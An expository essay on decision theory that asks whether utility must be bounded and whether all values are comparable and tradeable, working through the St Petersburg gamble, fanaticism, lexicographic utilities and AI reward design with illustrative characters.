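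## Must value have an upper limit?

Ruth runs a sea rescue service. She thinks that saving one more life matters as much as saving the first, no matter how many have already been saved, so if one life has a value of 1, ten billion lives have a value of ten billion. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow this as long as they apply only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But when an agent has to rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, or has beliefs about infinitely many possible worlds, expected utility works reliably only if value has an upper limit, and Ruth's view rules out such a limit.

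### A gamble worth more than any of its prizes

In the St Petersburg gamble, a puzzle from the early eighteenth century, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Suppose the prizes are lives. Heads on the first toss saves 2 people, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

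which is infinite. Ruth should therefore give up a certain rescue of any size for this gamble, although it has a 75 per cent chance of saving no more than four people.

Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, a St Petersburg gamble for dollars is worth only $4. But prizes that grow faster ($4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on) make the expected utility infinite again. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this point back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. Such a gamble exists for any utility function without an upper limit.

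If the continuity axiom covers such gambles, Ruth's preferences violate it too. She ranks the gamble above saving one person, and saving one person above saving nobody. Continuity then requires some mixture of the gamble and saving nobody to be exactly as good as saving one person. But even a one-in-a-billion chance of the gamble has infinite expected value, so every such mixture is better than saving one person. Leonard Savage's axioms, which are used to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences, also imply a limit on utility. *Utility need not be bounded* accepts the proof of this limit but faults the axioms. It proposes a modified set that allows every model Savage's axioms allow, as well as models with unbounded utility.

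Learning theorists usually assume a limit too, because nobody can guarantee low regret if one rare mistake could lose an unlimited amount of value. For example, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that when the fitness of a population of programs settles at a single level, expected utility settles too, provided that average utility is a continuous function of fitness over a bounded range. Without a bound, even a small chance of one catastrophic program could drive expected utility to minus infinity.

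### Why AIXI's sums do not converge

Since nobody can pay out unlimited prizes, the St Petersburg gamble may seem like a curiosity. But an agent with beliefs like AIXI's faces something similar in every choice, as de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved. His theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description.
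- Utility depends on what the agent perceives and is "computably unbounded from above". For any number, some finite series of percepts guarantees at least that much utility, and a program can find such a series.

The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, whatever the agent has observed so far. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined.

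The proof relies on short programs that output enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. For each program that outputs a number m, we can build an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then shows it percepts worth at least m. The environment's description can be computed from the program's, so its probability shrinks no faster than some computable function. Its utility can grow as fast as B. Probability times utility is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many of these environments, and a sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite total.

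These environments give reward no matter what the agent does. Every policy gets the same infinite or undefined value, so the agent has no basis for choosing one over another.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could consider fewer environments, or have a utility function that no program can compute. The theorem also doesn't apply to utilities that depend on something other than percepts, though their expected values may still diverge. He suggests that the simplest remedy may be an upper and lower limit on utility. His earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that, in a similar setting, expected utilities for a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

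Wyeth and Hutter require that histories with the same long opening have nearly equal utility. This also limits how high utility can go if the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, because there are then only finitely many openings of a given length, and histories that share a long enough opening differ little in utility.

### A thousandth of a life

Suppose Ruth accepts a limit and adopts the utility function

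u(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/10^10),

where n is the number of people who are safe. Utility rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and the value of saving one more person halves with every ten billion people already safe.

| People already safe | Value of one more, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 8 billion | about 0.57 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 |
| 100 billion | about 0.001 |
| 1 trillion | about 10⁻³⁰ |

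Ruth was convinced that all the entries in the right-hand column should be 1. And if n counts everyone, the value of pulling a man out of the North Sea depends on how many people are safe in distant galaxies.

This can be less harmful than it looks. Under Ruth's function, u(N + n) = u(N) + 2^(−N/10^10) · u(n). If N distant people are safe whatever she does, their existence multiplies the value of every rescue by the same factor, so her ranking of rescues stays the same. But it could change how she weighs rescues against other things. If her crew's Sunday off had a fixed value, a hundred billion distant people would make it count about a thousand times more relative to saving a drowning man. She can avoid this by adding up everything she values before applying the limit, so that the value of the Sunday off shrinks too.

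The defence fails when the number of distant people is uncertain and connected with the results of her choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case of this kind, and Ruth's function gives it definite numbers. Suppose a galaxy she can't affect contains a trillion safe people with probability one half, and is otherwise empty. She has two options:

- Save a trillion people with a chance of 1 in 20 trillion, in a situation where the galaxy is empty.
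- Save a trillion trillion people with a chance of one half, in exactly the situation where the galaxy is inhabited.

The second option would save a trillion times as many people and is ten trillion times as likely to succeed. But in an inhabited universe, utility is already so close to 1 that this option adds only about 4 × 10⁻³¹ to expected utility. The first option adds 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so Ruth should choose the first.

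In another of their cases, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors lived equally well, but can't rule out that somebody falsified the records. Under a bounded utility function, an act that helps a few people if the records are false may be better than one that helps everyone alive if the records are true, because if the past was good, the world is already close to the limit and further help adds almost nothing. So a limit does not prevent an agent from favoring long shots, although preventing this is one of the main reasons for wanting a limit.

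Ruth could count only the people she saves herself. Distant galaxies would then be irrelevant, but an experienced rescuer would have less reason than a novice to save the same man. She could also raise the limit, which would represent her conviction better but make her accept longer odds. If she replaces 10^10 with 10^100, the next life after a hundred billion is worth almost exactly as much as the first, but she must then prefer a 1-in-10^80 chance of saving 10^90 people to saving a billion for certain.

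A lower limit on how bad things can get is harder to defend. Beckstead and Thomas think extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. An agent with a lower limit would become almost indifferent to further suffering in a world that already contained enough of it, and would risk vastly more of it for a small chance of improvement. A high upper limit seems tolerable as an approximation for ordinary numbers of lives, but it still attributes to Ruth a belief she rejects.

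### The devil's tickets

The case for removing the limit looks strong when each step towards a larger prize only slightly lowers the chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. He then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and he dies that night.

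A bounded utility function makes him stop at some point. If his utility for x extra years is 1 − 2^(−x/100), he stops after the third exchange:

| Exchanges | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.99603 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.99601 |

He then refuses another 9,000 years to avoid an extra risk of one in a thousand. He would also refuse a million or a trillion more.

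Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good such prospects are must have one of three unattractive features:

- Timidity: some tiny decrease in the probability of a prize outweighs any increase in its size, however strictly one defines "tiny".
- Recklessness: for any certain good and any positive probability, however small, a large enough finite prize with that probability is better.
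- Intransitivity: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof uses the same steps as the devil example. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always compensate for a small decrease in its probability. A finite number of small decreases can take the probability from certainty to any positive value. By transitivity, the final prospect is better than the original certain good, so the theory is reckless.

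An expected-utility maximiser is reckless exactly when her utility function has no upper limit. She will give up a certain good x for a chance p of y whenever y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, and without a limit there is always such a y. Buchak's risk-weighted theory doesn't prevent recklessness either. With the risk function r(p) = p², y has to be worth more than 1/p² times as much as x, but if utility is unbounded, there is still always such a y.

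A raffle makes it harder to defend timidity on the grounds that a small risk to an enormous prize is itself serious. A machine saves 1,000 people if a raffle ticket wins, which has a 10 per cent chance. An engineer can change it to save 10,000 people in 99 per cent of wins but only 999 in the rest. The next change makes these numbers 100,000 and 998, and the one after that makes them a million and 997. Each change multiplies the number of people saved by ten in 99 per cent of wins and reduces it by one in the rest. After a thousand changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory must refuse some series of changes like this.

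### A lottery that is better than itself

Ruth might accept recklessness in order to value every life equally. But without a limit, she may be unable to rank some lotteries consistently. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical gamble, plus $100. The trip to make the swap costs only $50, so she goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still unresolved, which makes it worth more to her than any sum of money, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

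The same would have happened if the stranger's ticket had won a billion dollars. Staying at home would have been better whatever the result. If Lin foresees all this, she can stay at home. But in a variant of the story, she then pays $50 to avoid learning what her own ticket has won.

Lin violates an infinite version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another in every one of a series of cases that covers all the possibilities, it should be at least as good overall. Lin prefers her own ticket whatever the stranger's wins, and the stranger's whatever her own wins, but she can't prefer each ticket to the other overall. Assigning the gamble infinite value wouldn't help. It is sure to pay a finite amount, so anything worth more than every finite amount would also be worth more than the gamble.

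Russell and Isaacs point out that the arguments for the ordinary sure-thing principle, about dominated choices and paying to avoid information, apply equally to the infinite version. Someone who uses these arguments against Allais's choices can't easily dismiss them here. The infinite version rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. It doesn't quite require utilities to have a finite limit, since it allows some goods to be infinitely better than others.

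Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, reaches a contradiction without assuming a utility function, or even that preferences are complete or transitive. Consider a lottery that saves nobody with probability ½, one person with probability ¼, three with ⅛, nine with 1/16, and so on. Ruth would improve it by replacing each result with a better gamble:

- in place of saving nobody, an even chance of saving one person or nobody;
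- in place of saving one person, an even chance of saving three or nobody;
- in place of saving three, an even chance of saving nine or nobody, and so on.

Each replacement raises the expected number of lives saved. But in the new lottery the chance of saving nobody is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, the chance of saving one is ¼, the chance of saving three is ⅛, and so on. These are the same chances as in the original lottery, so the original lottery must be better than itself. To avoid this contradiction, Ruth would have to deny that replacing every part of a lottery with something better improves the whole.

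If outcomes can also be bad without limit, a weaker principle fails, namely that a lottery is better than nothing if its results can be divided into groups that are each better than nothing, and worse than nothing if they can be divided into groups that are each worse. Suppose a lottery saves 1 person with probability ½, kills 3 with ¼, saves 9 with ⅛, kills 27 with 1/16, and so on. If we group the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every group is worse than nothing, since ½ · 1 − ¼ · 3 = −¼ and the later groups are worse still. If we instead leave the first result by itself and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every group is better than nothing. The principle therefore implies that the lottery is both better and worse than nothing.

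Readers of Christiano's post objected that his proofs need lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. They suggested that Ruth could consider only finitely many possibilities at a time, which would avoid these contradictions. Christiano replied that if a child may later face any of infinitely many decisions, the parents raising that child already face infinitely many possible outcomes.

Another suggestion is that large effects might be so improbable that the sums converge. Ruth could assign a probability well below one in a trillion to the hypothesis that she can save a trillion people. De Blanc's theorem shows that AIXI's preference for simplicity does not provide such a penalty. Christiano thinks a penalty might make sense for the size of one person's influence, but not for the value of whole universes. A universe in which one decision affects an immense number of people could equally well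 contain that many people making ordinary decisions. The penalty also seems backwards, since Ruth would have to doubt that the universe has many inhabitants just because she cares about each of them.

Christiano finds it easiest to give up unbounded utility, and thinks that anyone committed to it should probably stop representing uncertainty by probabilities. Russell and Isaacs are less sure, and mention an imaginary Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough life. His preferences lead to the same trouble as Lin's, but they seem reasonable to Russell and Isaacs.

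### Ignoring tiny chances

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended a version of this, which he calls Nicolausian discounting. If Ruth ignores every chance below 1 in 100,000, she can value each life equally and still refuse the devil's later tickets.

In its simple form, the rule depends on how finely Ruth describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and if she lists them separately, she has to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extremes of the distribution instead. Ruth discards the best outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 100,000, and the worst, up to the same total, and uses the discarded outcomes only to break ties.

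The repaired rule still has odd results near the threshold. It can rank a chance of saving one person over an almost equal chance of saving 10^80 people, if the first chance is just above the threshold and the second just below. It can also rank a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of saving enough people over saving any given number for certain, and taking that chance is hardly less reckless than taking a chance of 1 in 100,000.

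Small chances can also add up. If Ruth ignores risks below 1 in 1,000, she will ignore a 1-in-2,000 risk of disaster on each voyage, but over a thousand voyages the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 per cent. If she judges all the voyages together instead, her advice depends on how much of her life she counts as one choice, as it did for Buchak's agents.

The rule also violates independence. With the same threshold, Ruth prefers a 1-in-600 chance of saving a thousand people to saving one for certain. Suppose a coin toss first decides whether the boat can sail. The larger rescue now has a 1-in-1,200 chance, which she ignores, so she plans to save the one person. If the toss allows the boat to sail, she then wants to change the plan. She might pay beforehand to prevent that change, like the holder of the Allais ticket.

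### Accepting the long odds

Philosophers often call recklessness "fanaticism", and some defend it. Harris's *Summary: In defence of fanaticism* illustrates the view with a donor who has £1,500. She can pay for mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or support a project to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would still consider it the better choice if the potential gain were large enough.

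Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Anyone who rejects it must refuse attractive trades like the devil's. She must also either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Her rankings must depend on remote events she can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Many theories that reject fanaticism also fail to rank two lotteries when the agent already knows how she would rank them after learning more.

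Kowalczyk's argument in *Saving Fanaticism* is closer to Ruth's own concern. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose the captain doesn't know who is where, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Sailing to the small island gives each person a 1/5 (3/15) chance of survival, while sailing to the large one gives each person ⅓ · ⅘, or 4/15. The large island is therefore better for everyone. Because it doesn't matter who is saved, it should still be better when the captain knows where everyone is.

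The same reasoning works for any numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, trying to reach it is better whenever pm is greater than n. However small p is, this holds if m is large enough. None of the people has to weigh a small chance of a large benefit, since each prefers a higher chance of survival. A rule that ignores small probabilities for the group therefore ignores a possibility that no member would want to ignore. Kowalczyk compares this with cases that Petra Kosonen has discussed.

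He also explains why people may be right to distrust particular long shots. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people. The expected number of people saved is 1.25, slightly better than saving one person for certain. But if the probability estimate could be off by even 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Hardly anyone can estimate such probabilities that precisely, so even a fanatic should often be unsure which option is better.

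With infinitely many people, however, his principles conflict. In one of his cases, an endless row of people is in danger. The first option saves the first person, the first two, the first four or the first eight, and so on, with probabilities ⅓, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. In each of these situations, the second option saves the same number of people from further along the row: the second person, the next two, the next four and so on. The options are equally good if only the number saved matters, but the first gives everyone a higher chance of survival. The person at the front is certain to live under the first option and certain to die under the second, and everyone else is twice as likely to live under the first. Restricting the argument to finite cases would avoid the conflict, but a fanatic who believes the universe may be infinite needs an argument that covers infinite cases too.

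Fanaticism can also spread from one moral theory to another. Suppose Ruth is 99 per cent sure that value has a limit. If she treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximises a weighted sum of the two theories' utilities, the sum has no limit, because one of its parts has none. Beckstead and Thomas see this as a possible objection to that approach. They add that a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. A civilisation of such agents might give up a utopia and spend its resources searching for infinite value that almost certainly doesn't exist.

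In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) responds to the paradox by arguing that people did without decision theory for most of history and can put it aside when values become huge. Ruth can do this, but a formal agent needs a rule for when to put the theory aside and what to do instead. If that rule ranks the devil's tickets, it too will have to be timid, reckless or intransitive.

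Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes, from fairly fanatical to fairly anti-fanatical, but rules out the most thorough versions of both. He also argues that the choice matters less in practice than it seems, because people are already very uncertain about how much value the world contains. When that uncertainty is large compared with what is at stake, theories that disagree about isolated gambles often recommend the option with the higher expected value. As *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* explains, his intermediate position involves incomplete preferences. Ruth could then decline to rank a certain rescue against a tiny chance of a vastly larger one, without judging them equally good.

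## Must all values be comparable and open to trade?

If Ruth leaves two rescues unranked, she violates completeness, which requires any two options to be either ranked or exactly equal. Other people can rank all their options but refuse to trade some things for any amount of something else. They may think, for example, that no number of mild headaches is as bad as the torture of one person. This view conflicts with the continuity axiom.

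### A headache or a risk of torture

Vera, who runs a charity that treats pain, ranks three outcomes from best to worst: nobody suffers, one person has a mild headache, and one person undergoes torture. Continuity requires that some gamble with a small chance of torture, perhaps one in a trillion, and otherwise no suffering, be exactly as bad as a certain headache. Vera should then accept any smaller chance of torture to spare somebody the headache. If she thinks no chance of torture is small enough to be worth taking, no ordinary utility function represents her ranking.

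Continuity allows a weaker view on which no number of headaches is as bad as torture. For example, torture could have a utility of −1 and n headaches a utility of −½(1 − 2^(−n/10^9)), which never falls below −½. This satisfies all the axioms. But each headache matters less when more people have one, and 2.4 billion headaches are worse than a 40 per cent risk of torture. Vera rejects both consequences. She thinks every person's headache is equally bad. In that case, if one headache is as bad as a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture, a trillion headaches are as bad as torture.

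Ordinary behaviour seems to support the axiom. People drive to the chemist for headache pills, even though driving carries a small risk of agonising injury. Vera could answer that most drivers never think about that risk, or that she objects to deliberate torture and not to accidents. The second answer is somewhat persuasive, but it makes her value depend on how suffering is caused as well as on its amount.

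### Can happiness make up for torture?

In 2025, utilitarians debated whether some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can offset it. A defender of this view imagined a perfectly rational egoist who will live through every life in the world, so that what is best for him is also best by utilitarian standards. The defender thinks this egoist would refuse 70 years of the worst conceivable torture, no matter how much happiness followed. The defender also argued that utilitarians can add up welfare without measuring it with a single number. They could describe each world by two numbers, one for catastrophic suffering and one for everything else, add each separately, and always compare the number for catastrophic suffering first.

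The view that no amount of happiness can offset the most intense suffering need not involve a sudden jump in the amount required. Suppose offsetting suffering of intensity s takes s/(10 − s) units of happiness. Intensity 9 then takes 9 units, 9.9 takes 99 and 9.99 takes 999, and at 10 no amount is enough.

One critic replied with a choice between two futures. The first contains 70 years of suffering that nothing can offset, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pigs. The second shortens that suffering by an hour but fills all the later lives with suffering just below the threshold at which nothing can offset it. The view implies that the second future is better. The defender conceded that this was a serious objection and became less confident of the view.

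It is hard to compromise by saying that happiness can't offset torture but that enough lesser suffering is worse than torture. Suppose a trillion headaches are worse than one torture, and some amount of happiness makes up for a trillion headaches. The headaches with that happiness are then at least as good as a world with none of these things, and the torture with the same happiness is better still, so happiness can offset torture. The argument relies only on transitivity and the assumption that adding the same happiness to both sides leaves the ranking unchanged.

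### From boiling water to a warm bath

In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that enough trivial pains must be worse than any agony. Boiling one person in water at 200 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit) is torture. Boiling a hundred people at 199.99 degrees seems worse, and ten thousand at 199.98 worse still. If the series continues this way and each step makes things worse, transitivity implies that putting 10^19,000 people in water at 105 degrees, the temperature of a hot bath, is worse than boiling one person at 200.

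Vera must say that at some step a hundredth of a degree matters more than any number of extra victims. She could soften this by pointing out that a less intense pain is a different kind of pain. But Bentham's Bulldog also varies duration. If we shorten a ten-minute pain at the higher intensity one second at a time, multiplying the victims at each step, we end up with many one-second pains that together seem worse than the original. Replacing each of those with ten minutes of pain at an imperceptibly lower intensity seems worse still. Vera would have to deny one of these comparisons too.

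A reader objected that small things do not always add up to large ones. A single gamma ray can knock an electron loose but a trillion radio waves can't, and light touch and agony involve different nerve fibres. This could explain why pain begins at a particular temperature, but not why one intensity of pain should outweigh any number of slightly milder ones. The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposed putting the threshold instead at harms that interfere with a person's global life projects. *Still Lives for Headaches* (Schönherr 2017) rejects this proposal and another by Alex Voorhoeve. One difficulty with Dorsey's threshold is that, in the series of baths, a hundredth of a degree might make the difference between a burn that ends a pianist's career and one that doesn't.

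Bentham's Bulldog also repeats an argument by Michael Huemer about risk. Suppose one option spares everyone on Earth a stubbed toe, and another has a one-in-N chance of preventing a single torture, where N is extremely large. Sparing the toes seems better. If it is better in each of N separate galaxies, it should be better in all of them together. But choosing the second option in every galaxy would prevent one torture on average, with about a 63 per cent chance of preventing at least one. So enough stubbed toes seem to outweigh a torture.

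These arguments make Vera's view harder to defend, and her intuition about trillions of headaches is weak evidence against them, because people are bad at imagining large numbers. For example, people will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. But if she understands all this and still puts preventing torture first, a theory of human values has to be able to represent her ranking.

### Utilities with more than one number

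Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered utilities for people like Vera, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), and Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in the early 1950s. He kept completeness, transitivity and independence but dropped continuity. Each outcome then gets a list of numbers instead of one, and the list for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the lists for its outcomes. The agent compares two lotteries by their first numbers, and uses the second only if the first are exactly equal. These utilities are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. If there are finitely many outcomes, a finite list is enough.

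Vera's list could be (−number of tortures, −number of headaches). A 1 per cent risk of torture with a billion headaches gives (−0.01, −10^9), and a 2 per cent risk with no headaches gives (−0.02, 0), so she prefers the 1 per cent risk. She can add any multiple of the first number to the second without changing her ranking, but adding any nonzero multiple of the second to the first would change it.

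Giving torture an infinitely negative utility would not have the same effect. A 1 per cent chance and a 2 per cent chance of minus infinity both have an expected value of minus infinity, so Vera would have no reason to reduce the risk from 2 per cent to 1. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) discusses this problem in cancer treatment, where designers want a learning system to avoid a patient's death above all else. An infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designers have to choose an arbitrary finite one.

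The name refers to the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which says that any positive number, however small, will exceed any other number if you add it to itself enough times. In one of Alexander's examples, a red button always pays 1, while a blue button pays an infinite amount on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing on other presses. If a designer replaces the infinite reward with a million, the agent will eventually give up on the blue button. After 2^20 blue presses, the next payment is 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would pay more than a million over that many presses.

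Alexander therefore suggests taking rewards from a larger number system. The simplest he considers is the formal Laurent series, sums such as −3/ε + 5 + 2ε, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. If a death is worth −1/ε, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death outweighs any finite amount of nausea but is still better than a two-in-a-thousand risk. The hyperreal and surreal numbers have more levels of infinity, but nobody can fully specify the hyperreals, and the surreals would need elaborate symbolic software. Vera needs only two levels. Alexander also concludes that learning from real-number rewards will probably not produce human-level AI. This does not follow, because a system trained with real numbers can still learn to reason about infinite ones.

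*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's theory to agents that act repeatedly. It describes an outcome so unsafe that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Lotteries can then be ranked using two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected utility of the safe outcomes. Even without continuity, a finite problem still has a policy that is best from every starting point, depends only on the current state and involves no randomising, as long as the agent discounts later rewards.

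The two-number model treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, though, so once one torture is certain, the agent no longer cares about anything else, including a second torture. Vera's own list avoids this problem by counting tortures.

### A change of one part in 10^30

Suppose Vera can either cure a billion headaches or reduce the probability of one torture by 10⁻³⁰. With lexicographic utilities, she must reduce the probability of torture. Nearly everything she does probably has some minute effect on the probability of torture somewhere, so her second number will almost never matter. A critic in the 2025 debate pointed out that someone with this view should not choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream by taste until she knows that both carry exactly the same risk of extreme suffering. The defender accepted that any reduction in that risk takes priority. This resembles the recklessness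 of agents with unbounded utilities, except that here no finite prize can outweigh the tiny probability.

Vera could ignore small differences. Suppose she lets headaches decide whenever two risks of torture differ by less than one percentage point:

| Plan | Risk of torture | Headaches |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 per cent | 3,000 |
| B | 0.6 per cent | 2,000 |
| C | 1.2 per cent | 1,000 |

She then prefers B to A and C to B, because the risks are close and she decides by headaches. But she prefers A to C, because those risks are more than a point apart. This repair therefore makes her preferences circular, which violates transitivity. She could instead consider only plans whose risk is within one point of the lowest available, then decide by headaches. She would choose B from all three plans. If plan A became unavailable, the lowest risk would be 0.6 per cent, and she would switch to C, even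 though she would not have chosen A.

She could also give torture a very large weight. If any two of her options either carry the same risk of torture or differ in risk by at least one in a million, and they never differ by more than a billion headaches, she can count a torture as slightly more than 10^15 headaches. A single number then gives exactly the lexicographic ranking. But the same weight may fail when new options are added. For example, a plan that reduced the risk by one in a trillion would outweigh only about a thousand headaches.

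A Markov reward generally can't express lexical priority. Skalse and Abate consider an agent with several rewards and a rule for combining them into a ranking of policies. They prove that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem about combining different people's preferences. But no fixed weights can reproduce lexical priority among all policies, because an agent can randomise its actions to make differences in the top reward arbitrarily small. Suppose one unit of the top reward counts as a million units of the next. An agent that gains a ten-millionth of a unit of the first and loses one unit of the second does better under lexical priority but worse under the weighted sum.

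The same theorem explains why no single Markov reward could rank policies by the lower of two children's expected treats. It also rules out single Markov rewards for two rules that use thresholds. As with lexical priority, the exceptions are trivial:

| Rule for ranking policies | When a single Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|
| Lexical priority | No two rewards give genuinely different rankings, apart from exact reversals |
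| Count how many rewards reach their thresholds | Every reward either always or never reaches its threshold |
| Bring one reward up to a threshold, then maximise another | The two rewards rank policies identically, or the threshold makes no difference between policies |

### Spending a safety margin

The last rule in the table is a hard constraint, which many people find more natural than lexical priority. Vera could require the risk of torture to stay below 1 per cent and then prevent as many headaches as possible. She would no longer allow a billion headaches in order to reduce the risk of torture by 10⁻³⁰, but she would also see no benefit in reducing it from 0.9 per cent to zero.

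Constraints have a less obvious cost, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with an agent that chooses L or R twice. Each of the four possible histories has a base reward and a second reward, which we can think of as a safety score:

| History | Base reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent maximises its expected base reward while keeping its expected safety score at or above 0. It prefers any lottery that meets this constraint to any that doesn't.

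Let A be an even chance of RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has an expected base reward of 0.5 and a safety score of 0, so it meets the condition. B has a base reward of 1 but a safety score of −1, so it fails the condition and the agent prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss gives the agent RR on heads, and A or B on tails. The lottery with A has an expected base reward of 0.25 and a safety score of 0.5. The lottery with B has an expected base reward of 0.5 and a safety score of 0. Both meet the condition, so the agent prefers the lottery with B for its higher reward. Mixing each option equally with RR has reversed the agent's preference, which violates independence.

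Continuity fails too. Let B′ be an even chance of LR and RR, with a base reward of 0 and a safety score of 0. The agent ranks A above B′ and B′ above LR. But mixing A with any chance of LR, however small, pushes the safety score below 0, so the mixture is worse than B′. Without LR, it is just A, which is better than B′. No mixture is exactly as good as B′. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option here, which must be a slip, because RR meets the condition.)

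The reversal occurs because RR is safer than the constraint requires, so the agent can use the surplus to offset the danger of LL. That is reasonable for a budget, but it is not what most people mean by a prohibition. Somebody who thinks torture is never permissible does not become free to torture on tails because she would have behaved very safely on heads. Shakerinava and colleagues add that, under a constraint, the best policy may have to choose some actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts. Lexical priority avoids both problems because it violates only continuity.

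### Two careers

Unlike Vera, Idris has no definite ranking. He has offers from a law firm and an orchestra, and after a great deal of thought he doesn't consider either career better. If they were exactly equally good, an extra £500 a year should make the law firm's offer better, but Idris doesn't think it does.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Law with the extra money is better than law without it. If law without the extra money and the orchestra were equally good, transitivity would make law with the extra money better than the orchestra. It is not better, so the two careers are not equally good, and neither is better than the other. Joseph Raz took this pattern as a mark of incommensurability. Ruth Chang argues that the options can still be comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On either view, Idris's ranking violates completeness.

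An obvious objection is that one career may be better without Idris knowing it. If the difference could be large, £500 would not settle which is better, so he would say the same things. Chang answers with simpler cases, such as whether coffee or tea tastes better to somebody. The drinker is an authority on her own taste and can try both, so she has less to be ignorant of, yet she may still find that a slightly better cup of coffee doesn't settle the question. This makes ignorance a less convincing explanation, though "better" may simply be vague in such cases.

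Idris has to take one job or the other. His choice does not show that he preferred the job he took, though an economist might infer his ranking from it. If he would make the same choice after a small improvement to either offer, he has not treated the two as equal.

### A committee of utility functions

Bowling and colleagues mention that Robert Aumann had dropped the completeness axiom by 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can still agree with every preference the agent has. But that function also ranks options the agent leaves unranked, so nobody could recover Idris's attitude from it. Later theorists used a set of utility functions instead. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

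Two functions are enough for Idris. The first gives more weight to security and the second to music:

| Option | Security | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Law, L | 10 | 5 |
| Law with £500 more, L⁺ | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Orchestra, O | 6 | 9 |

L⁺ scores higher than L under both functions, but each law offer scores higher than the orchestra under one function and lower under the other. The set ranks one option above another only when that option scores higher under every function.

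It can also have unexpected implications. A teaching job worth 6.5 for security and 5.5 for music is neither better nor worse than L or O. But a coin toss between L and O is worth 8 for security and 7 for music, so Idris should prefer the toss to the teaching job. If he thinks teaching is a sensible compromise, he needs a different pair of functions or has to give up independence.

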